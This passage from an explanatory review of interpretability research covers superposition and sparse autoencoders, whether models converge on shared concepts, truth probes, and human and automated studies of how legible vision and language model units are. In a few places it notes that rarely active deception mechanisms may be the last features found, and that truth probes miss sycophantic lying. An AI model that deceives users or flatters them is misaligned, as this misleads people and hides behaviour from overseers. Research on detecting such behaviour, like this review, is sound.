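The example was favourable because the task has an exact, short rule and mathematicians had already developed the ideas needed to recognise it. There may be no short rule for recognising pedestrians, as Hinton suggested, and a scientific model could find a rule that relies on mathematics nobody knows yet. A large language model probably contains both general rules and long lists of exceptions, and many of these share neurons.

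### Rare features are the most exposed

Compression can clearly make individual neurons harder to read, but it is much less of an obstacle to naming a particular feature once someone has found its direction.

Superposition is a greater threat to the share of a model's activity that people can account for, and that share matters most for ruling out deception. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature had its own neuron, researchers could list all of a model's features by going through its neurons. With superposition, researchers don't know how many features there are, so they can't tell when their list is complete. Any missing features may be in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reproduce.

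The gaps are likely to be worst for features that rarely matter. As features became sparser in the toy networks, the least important ones went into superposition first, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions longer. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, a small dictionary likewise recovers the most common features, and rarer ones appear only as it grows. A mechanism for deception that operates only in unusual circumstances could therefore be both heavily mixed with other features and among the last an SAE would find.

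Compression also makes a computation harder to follow, because a reader can find information that the model doesn't use. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows that even a random layer of neurons can contain readable information about whether two features are present together. Shi and colleagues therefore treat detecting such a combination as only a starting point for testing whether the model uses it, and that testing adds work for every feature.

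Better tools could reduce that work, and developers could also train models to use less superposition, probably at some cost in performance.

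## Do more capable networks converge on concepts people share?

Even if a tool could separate a network's features perfectly, people would still have to understand them. That would be much easier if capable networks learned concepts people already have, which Olah expected to happen as networks approached human-level capability.

Debates about convergence tend to conflate three claims: that models resemble one another, that models resemble people, and that people can interpret models' internals. Most measurements test only the first.

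### Why the world might favour certain concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). One of his examples is a box of bouncing balls, a simple model of a gas. Tiny uncertainties about the balls grow with every collision, so their exact positions soon become useless for prediction. A few numbers remain useful, such as the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Similarly, to predict a gearbox's behavior, you need the angle of each gear but not the positions of its atoms.

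Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

Machines could all learn the same concepts even if people don't have those concepts yet. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gave the example of zero, which seems natural now but was missing from some ancient cultures. People today may lack other concepts that a very capable AI would find just as natural.

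*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. It considers two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. Roughly, a variable can be translated if it accounts for the whole connection between separate parts of a system and an observer could work it out from any one part. The temperature of a gas in a box comes close to meeting these conditions, because a thermometer at either end can measure it. The theorem doesn't establish how many of a real network's concepts meet them.

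### Measuring whether models agree

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world.

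To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and the captions that went with them. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then checked how many items were on both lists. With $n$ pairs and $k$ neighbours, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{vision}}(i)\cap N_{\text{language}}(i)|}{k}$$

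where $N(i)$ is the list of neighbours for item $i$. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. The scores that Huh and colleagues measured reached 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether this counts as strong agreement blurred by noise or as weak agreement.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, although the level of agreement was less clear than this trend. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. Huh and colleagues grouped these models by performance, so their analysis comes closer to testing capability than a comparison of sizes would.

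They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which a model learns which observations tend to occur close together. If $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are the model's activations for two observations, training leads to

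$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of the two occurring together and $c$ is a constant. The left side measures how similar the activations are. If apples and red things occur together equally often in photographs and in text, a vision model and a language model should represent them as equally similar. As a check, Huh and colleagues worked out the similarities between colours from the pixels of photographs and from the words of texts. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

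The proof requires each picture to correspond to exactly one description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data doesn't meet this condition, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### How much of the agreement holds up

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures give higher scores by chance when models have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the score of the most similar pair of layers, which tends to be higher when models have more layers to compare.

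To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then measured the similarity scores again. The correction lowered the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and language-model performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, their representations become more alike in which things are close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

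Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. When they expanded the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A small collection contains few cars, so both models match a picture of a car to those few. In a huge collection, the vision model might find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make. Two models of the same kind still agreed fairly well in the larger collections, with scores of 0.35 to 0.62.

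Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the score stayed stable. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore attribute the collapse at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison. They also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend in overall similarity, so they consider wider convergence an open question. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) had reported that models agree on the links that connect a whole collection, not just on close neighbours. But Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour.

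The tendency of more capable language models to agree more closely with vision models may also be weakening. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that models with higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer agreed more closely with vision models. The trend partly continued on two older tests of language prediction and common sense. So vision and language models share broad categories, but there is little sign that the strongest ones are converging on a single detailed representation of the world.

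### Truth is easier to find in larger models

Someone trying to read a model's internals cares more about particular concepts than about average similarity, and truth is one of the most useful concepts to read. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction, so a simple probe can tell true statements from false ones.

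In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes had found truth or only something correlated with it. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated versions. A probe that had only learned to recognise familiar pairings, such as Paris with France, would wrongly label "Paris is not in France" as true. The table gives the results for several of Meta's Llama models.

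| Model | Billions of parameters | Topics where the probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70 | 6 of 6 |

Size doesn't fully explain the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, but it is newer and more capable, and it did as well as the 13-billion-parameter model. However, Bao and colleagues set a low standard, counting anything better than guessing as a success.

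The result also depends on which layers researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers were nearly perfect on simple statements but got negated ones backwards. Probes on the middle layers handled both.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why a model would represent truth. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so working out whether a text is accurate helps a model predict what comes next. The paper's toy model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones.

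A direction learned this way may not cover every kind of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes carried over well between most subjects but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Training after the initial text-prediction stage moved the model's representation of this kind of lying even further from those of other kinds. Plain facts seem to become more legible in stronger models, but sycophantic lying, an important form of deception, does not.

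Larger models may also use concepts that are less tied to particular words. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Shared features make a model easier for people to interpret because one label can cover several languages, but a comparison of two models can't establish a general trend.

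### Do better vision models see more like people?

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) compared vision models with people in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*. People had looked at sets of three pictures and picked the odd one out. For each set, the researchers identified the two pictures a model represented most similarly and counted the third as its choice. A model's size and architecture made almost no difference to how often its choices matched people's. Its training data and objective mattered much more.

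The team later showed in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2025) that developers can deliberately improve the match between models and people. After training on a large set of simulated human judgments, vision models agreed with people more and did better on several tests of generalisation.

Comparisons with the brain are less consistent. As early image classifiers became more accurate, they also became better at predicting the activity of neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a brain area that helps primates recognise objects. Using recordings from this area, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that the trend had reversed, and that the most accurate classifiers increasingly relied on different parts of the image from those the area responds to.

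Later studies didn't find a general decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) tested over 600 models trained under controlled conditions. As the models grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, while their match to neural activity levelled off. Raugel and colleagues (2025) varied the size, training time and training images of a single family of models, and compared them with recordings of human brain activity. The largest models trained on the images most typical of human life matched the brain best. The decline that Linsley and colleagues saw therefore probably reflects how developers pursued accuracy, not accuracy itself. None of these studies tested whether people could understand the models' features.

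### Models can agree on things people can't see

Image classifiers can agree with one another in ways that don't help people interpret them. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph very slightly and make a classifier label it a toaster when people still see an apple. Other classifiers, trained separately, often mislabel the same altered photograph.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks can share useful features that people can't see. The researchers added faint patterns to photographs so that a network classified, for example, a picture of a dog as a cat, and then labelled the picture "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, but a new classifier trained on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The faint patterns were real evidence of cats that both networks could use.

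The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares such cases with the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. Squid face some of the same pressures but look very different, because they have no backbone to build on. Models may likewise converge because their designs and data are similar, and diverge when these change. The essay describes a design change that made a classifier's concepts more like human ones. The classifier had to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. To make it mistake an elephant for a dinosaur, an attack had to turn the elephant green and add spikes.

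A network could judge the similarity of pictures exactly as people do and still be hard to read. An engineer could mix its neurons together by rotating the space of activations, then adjust the next layer to compensate. The network's outputs and the distances between its activations would stay the same, so its similarity judgments would still match people's. But a neuron that once represented dogs might no longer represent anything recognisable, even though a probe could still find the direction that represents dogs.

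Similarity scores also can't determine what a feature represents, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). If a feature is active for horses and also for cows seen in the dark, it might represent horses and sometimes activate in error, or it might represent a broader category that includes both. Finding the same feature in two models wouldn't show which interpretation is correct.

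In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed that networks with the same output can have very different internals. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. Changing one weight in the bred skull network could open and close the mouth, while changing a weight in the trained one usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled, because it splits up things that belong together and mixes things that should be separate.

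They suspect that large models have the same problem, but their experiment doesn't establish it. Learning that mouths open would do little to help a network draw a single skull, but it would help a model trained on millions of pictures. Koepke and colleagues cite the experiment for the narrower point that models can behave alike without sharing internal structure.

People can also read a network that doesn't think like them, as researchers did with the modular addition network and its trigonometry.

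### What happens when models learn beyond human data?

Training on human text and photographs explains at least part of the convergence. A model that predicts a picture's caption has to divide the picture into categories that English has words for. Vision models trained on captions agreed with language models more than other vision models did in the comparisons by Huh and colleagues, and they agreed less after further training on image classification alone. Vision models that never saw text still showed some agreement, so captions aren't the whole explanation. But even those models learned from photographs that people chose to take, and developers often set out to build systems that reason like people.

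*An Ontology of Representations* argues that models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, not on reality itself. Current evidence can't rule this out, because most of the models in these studies learned from material people produced.

If convergence comes mainly from human data, it could weaken as models learn more from other sources. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model is rewarded for solving problems, so it can benefit from useful concepts whether or not anyone has written about them. Huh and colleagues also warn that their argument applies only to systems trained for many tasks, since a specialised system might do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

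Convergence would probably differ between kinds of concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts such as "dog" and "chair" should remain familiar, because people decide what belongs in those categories and an AI may best predict their decisions by using the same features they use. Theoretical concepts are less likely to remain familiar. People have kept roughly the same idea of a dog since ancient Greece but have replaced much of their physics, and a very capable AI could replace it again. It could also invent concepts for specialised tasks that people have never had reason to think about.

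People have struggled with each other's specialised concepts too. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* described traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency port, although it sometimes didn't exist. The anthropologists had considerable difficulty working out what the navigators meant, even though they had the same kind of brain and could ask the navigators questions.

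## Are better vision models easier or harder for people to understand?

The studies of convergence didn't test whether people could interpret a model's features. This is easy to test in vision models, because anyone can look at the pictures that activate a neuron and guess what they have in common. But Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that researchers have put almost all their effort into building and comparing interpretability methods, and very little into finding out whether models are becoming more interpretable.

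The few existing comparisons suggest that newer and more accurate vision models are no easier for people to understand than older ones, and are often somewhat harder. It is much less clear that capability is the cause of the difference.

### A guessing game with nine models

Zimmermann and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2023 and found no newer model easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1). Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit of the network and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

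The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million labelled ones. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. The researchers based their results on the 76,000 responses that passed every quality check, such as whether the participant had answered the obvious practice questions correctly.

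People chose correctly about 80% of the time for each model, and most of the differences between models weren't statistically significant. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, had no clear relation to how well people understood their units from photographs. People did worse with synthetic images, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and their scores with these images were somewhat lower for the more accurate models.

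The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the new photographs were the most extreme ones available. When the researchers retested two models with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation, people's accuracy fell sharply. Units that were easy in the first test didn't reliably stay easy. Participants could often recognise what activated a unit most, but from this they learned little about how it behaved on other images.

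### Scoring 835 models without people

Participants received about $12,000 in total for judging fewer than a hundred units per model. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program.

The program plays the same guessing game using DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph, it takes the average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If the result is $\Delta_+$ for the correct photograph and $\Delta_-$ for the other, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

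$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)}}$$

where the constant $\alpha$ brings the scores into roughly the same range as people's. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for individual units, which is about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The program also predicted which untested units new participants would find easy or hard.

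Zimmermann and colleagues used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6.

The differences between models came mostly from their least readable units. The clearest units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model. But in the models whose units varied most, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5, which means the examples barely helped people tell what activated them. A low-ranked model can therefore have many units as clear as GoogLeNet's, along with many that people can't read.

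The researchers also tracked one ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, through 100 passes over its training images, which kept size, design and data constant. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while its accuracy kept rising. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people easily recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. This is unusually direct evidence that neurons can become less legible as a model becomes more capable, though it comes from only one network.

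### Unreadable neurons, readable features

Superposition could explain part of this decline, and some of the 2024 results fit that explanation. Wider layers, which have more room for features, tended to score higher. An SAE also helped where the neurons were relatively unclear. In one ResNet-50 layer, the neurons averaged 0.854, while the features of an SAE with ten times as many units reached 0.922. In a GoogLeNet layer whose neurons already averaged 0.912, SAEs made little difference.

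Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation on people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They compared two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, using a method related to the SAE that describes activations by adding a few directions together, without subtracting any. The 481 participants found these directions easier to recognise than neurons, especially in later layers.

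ResNet50 was clearly more interpretable than the other model when people judged directions, but this difference didn't show when they judged neurons. Each of ResNet50's directions involved more neurons, a sign of heavier superposition, so judging single neurons had put it at a disadvantage. ResNet50 is also the more accurate model, with far fewer parameters. The more capable model in this pair was therefore more legible, but only to people with a tool that separated its features.

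This weakens the 2023 and 2024 rankings as evidence of a decline, because those rankings used neurons. The more accurate models might have had concepts that are harder to understand, or they might just have had more superposition.

### A shortcut in the guessing game

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identifies another flaw in the guessing game. If the photographs that activate a unit least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can choose the other one without knowing what the unit responds to.

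To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have been right 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of small patches.

In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, because people scored more than 26 points above its baseline and 23 points above ResNet-50's. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible over the baseline. For ResNet-50, people gained 23 of a possible 40 points, or 57.5%. They gained 56.9% of the possible points for ViT-B/32, so the two models are nearly tied.

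So the experiment shows that small differences in the older rankings are untrustworthy, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to read. The same shortcut can inflate the automated scores, since the program also compares each photograph with the weakly activating examples.

### Pointing at features and naming them

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that don't offer a wrong answer to eliminate, and used them to compare six vision transformers, five of them the same "Base" size. Two were supervised models, which learn from photographs that people have labelled. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and use for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions.

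The researchers trained an SAE on one late layer of each model. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most for classifying it, which gave them about 6,000 features in all. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heatmaps marking where in the photographs it was active.

In the pointing task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on how the activation at that point ranks among all the points in the photograph. If the click is at percentile $p$ and the average activation is at percentile $m$, a click above the average scores

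$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

For example, if the average activation is at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th scores 0.75. A click at the average scores 0.5, no matter how much of the picture the feature covers.

In the naming task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a separate AI model to measure how well each description matched the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active (plausibility). They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were (agreement).

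Their analysis covered about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table shows the median scores for pointing, plausibility and agreement, and the average confidence. Pointing scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
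| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All six models scored well above chance, which is 50 for pointing and about 0.19 for plausibility. ViT-B beat every foundation model on all three measures of understanding. It also beat the smaller ViT-S at pointing and agreement, so among models trained on labels, the larger one was if anything easier to understand.

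The size of the gap depends on how the heatmaps are drawn. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps drawn another way, ViT-B still led DINOv2 by 9 points and SigLIP by 16. But its lead over DINOv3 shrank to 1.4 points, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The plausibility results were more robust, as six alternative AI judges also rated ViT-B above all four foundation models.

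The SAEs add some uncertainty to the comparison. They accounted for about 72% of the variance in ViT-B's activations and 90% in SigLIP's, so poor reconstruction can't explain why SigLIP did badly. But ViT-B's SAE left more out, and nobody tested how legible the missing part was. If it was the hardest part to understand, the comparison made ViT-B look more legible than it is.

### Is legibility unrelated to capability?

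Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of task performance. They compared the three measures with the models' results on photo classification, segmentation (labelling each part of a picture) and perceptual grouping (working out which patches belong to the same object), and found no statistically significant correlations.

| Task | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
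|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

With six models, this is weak evidence of independence. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the two rankings can differ by no more than two swaps between neighbours. The paper calls its figures rank correlations, but some of them can't arise from ranking six models without ties, so they are probably ordinary correlations, which have to reach about 0.81. If better models really were harder to read, with a true correlation of −0.6, a study of this size would usually not produce a significant result.

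All six correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, and most are sizeable. They overlap as evidence, because all six come from the same models and the three measures of understanding largely agree. Still, they fit a moderate decline in legibility at least as well as they fit no relationship. Only the grouping results suggest no relationship.

The study also can't separate capability from training. The foundation models were better at classification than the supervised ones and harder to read, so the difference between the two groups could produce a negative correlation by itself. Comparing the foundation models with one another removes the contrast with supervised training. DINOv2 and SigLIP classify photographs about as accurately as CLIP but scored roughly 8 points lower at pointing. DINOv3, one of the most capable of the six, did about as well as CLIP. Something other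 than accuracy must account for these differences.

### Does training explain the gap?

Supervised training directly pushes a model to learn categories that people have named. The test may also have favoured supervised models, since it used ImageNet photographs and selected the features that mattered most for sorting them into ImageNet's categories. A foundation model might have readable features that the test didn't examine, such as ones for medical scans or street signs. The foundation models also learned from different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the training objective alone.

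Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed superhuman features, which work well but make little sense to people. Such features would fit the final drop in Olah's curve, but the experiment doesn't test for them. People could fail to understand a feature because it is beyond human understanding, or because it mixes several ordinary things.

Their own results on locality point towards the more ordinary explanation. A feature is local if its activity is concentrated in a small part of the image, such as a dog's ear, instead of spread over the dog and the grass behind it. For a heatmap with $n$ pixels and values $x_i$, they measured locality as

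$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum x_i \big/ \sqrt{\sum x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

This score is 0 if every pixel is equally active and 1 if only one is active. With 100 pixels, a feature equally active in 25 of them scores 0.56, and one equally active in only 4 scores 0.89. Models whose features were more local did better on all three measures of understanding, with correlations of 0.91 for pointing, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement.

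Six models are too few to establish that locality causes legibility, and there is some evidence against it. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether units with more concentrated activity were easier to understand and found no reliable relationship. But they compared neurons within a model, not the SAE features of different models, and superposition could have hidden the effect. The formula also ignores whether active pixels are adjacent. When Colin and colleagues measured how tightly activity was grouped, the trend was in the same direction but was significant only for agreement.

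The interpretability of a model's features may also depend on how closely its similarity judgments match people's. Models that matched people on broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass, tended to have more interpretable features, though the result was significant in only one of two datasets. Matching people on fine visual detail didn't help. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) draw the same distinction in a companion paper, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

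DINOv3 is the most interesting case because its developers tried to preserve local information. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that long training made the activations for individual patches less useful in models with more than about 300 million parameters. Learning to understand an image as a whole can conflict with keeping its parts distinct. They counter this with Gram anchoring, which penalises the model if the similarity between any two patches in an image drifts from what it was in an earlier version of the model.

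If local features are easier to read, this suggests that large vision models trained without labels will become less legible by default, but that developers can counteract the decline. DINOv3 scored 79.6 for pointing, against 71.0 for DINOv2, which is encouraging. But the DINOv3 model tested was a small one trained to imitate a model with 7 billion parameters, and DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in more than Gram anchoring. A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in Gram anchoring and compare how well people understand them.

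The effect of anchoring may also change with size. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the standard method with a version that takes its reference similarities from a DINO model. In a Base-sized model, the new version made it much easier to match the same part of an object across different views. In a larger model, it didn't do so consistently, but it preserved more information about appearance in the deep layers. Neither result shows how people would interpret the features. The vision models in these human experiments have fewer than 150 million parameters, so nobody has shown whether the gap between supervised and foundation models grows or disappears at the scale of the largest vision models.

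### Confidence without understanding

People's confidence is a poor guide to which models they understand. Participants in the naming task felt most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 came last for pointing and agreement, and second to last for plausibility. Its features often gave people a definite idea of what they were looking at, but that idea varied from person to person.

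The confidence ratings for all six models were close together, so DINOv2's lead is small. More importantly, confidence didn't fall along with understanding. Other researchers have used DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations, and Colin and colleagues warn that a model can feel more interpretable than it is.

Confidence can help in judging whether a single answer is right. For almost every model in the 2023 guessing game, people who saw photographs were usually more accurate when they felt sure. With synthetic images, this was true for at most two models. A researcher who browses a model's features and finds them clear should therefore check whether other people describe them the same way and can predict where the features will be active in new images.

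## What happens to neurons and features as language models grow?

In the vision experiments, people judged a unit by looking at pictures. Judging a neuron in a language model is slower because it means reading many passages of text, so researchers mostly have AI models do it. This lets them compare language models of very different sizes, but the results depend on the scoring method as well as on the models being compared.

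### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the explanation alone, much as Claude later did for Bricken and colleagues. The explanation score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

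Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (roughly one in 300) had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these well-explained neurons weren't very interesting.

The team also tried the method on models of different sizes, and it worked worse on larger ones. In *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the study, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. Scores also fell from the early layers of a model to the later ones, which OpenAI suggested might be why larger models scored lower.

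A layer can contain things people can understand even when its neurons score low. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the average neuron scored 0.147. The researchers then searched the same layer for directions that were easier to explain. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. Since the search was designed to find explainable directions, it shows that they exist, but not that they account for most of what the layer does.

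Even a high score could be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron responded to all the texts that fit its GPT-4 explanation and to no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation affected the model's use of the concept. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the effect that their explanations implied.

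The 2023 result is now mainly of historical interest. Better explainer models got higher scores on the same neurons, and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Because the explainer stayed the same while the subject models grew, the study shows that larger models were harder for that explainer to describe using short explanations of single neurons. It can't show how much of the decline would remain with a better explainer or better-chosen units.

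### Larger models can also have clearer neurons

Another way to study neurons is to start with a concept and look for the neurons that represent it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) did this for more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, in seven Pythia models. These open language models share a design and training data but range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes that could read only a few neurons, then checked how many neurons a probe needed to detect each feature.

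On average, features were concentrated in fewer neurons in the larger models, though the trend varied by feature. Some features gained a neuron of their own as the models grew, others split into several more specific features, and others showed no clear pattern.

This result and the falling scores that Bills and colleagues found can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. A large model might have clear neurons for French and many other concepts that people thought to look for, along with a much larger number of neurons that nobody can explain. Researchers who start from familiar concepts would then find more of them in larger models, even though they would understand a smaller share of neurons picked at random.

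A newer experiment suggests that how a model grows matters. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares ordinary language models of different widths, or numbers of neurons per layer. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation and used it to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The narrowest model scored 0.565, a model four times as wide scored 0.605, and one 32 times as wide scored 0.667.

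The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, but the overall direction is the opposite of the 2023 trend. This fits Olah's suggestion that a model with more neurons may need to store fewer features in shared neurons. Extra layers could make neurons harder to explain while extra width makes them easier, but this is a guess because the two studies used different models and scoring methods. Width alone didn't make the neurons very readable. By comparison, a model of the same width that the researchers designed to use few neurons at a time scored 0.866.

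### A few hundred neurons can control a behaviour

By 2024, many researchers had switched from studying neurons to studying SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had put neurons at an unfair disadvantage.

The problem was where researchers had measured. Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which computes the activations of its neurons and then mixes them to produce an output. Earlier comparisons used the individual numbers in this output, each of which combines contributions from many neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations from before the mixing.

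They tested both choices on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences whose verb must agree with the subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do". They looked for the smallest set of units that could control the choice of verb. To check a set, they replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also replaced only the activations of the units in the set to see whether the preference disappeared.

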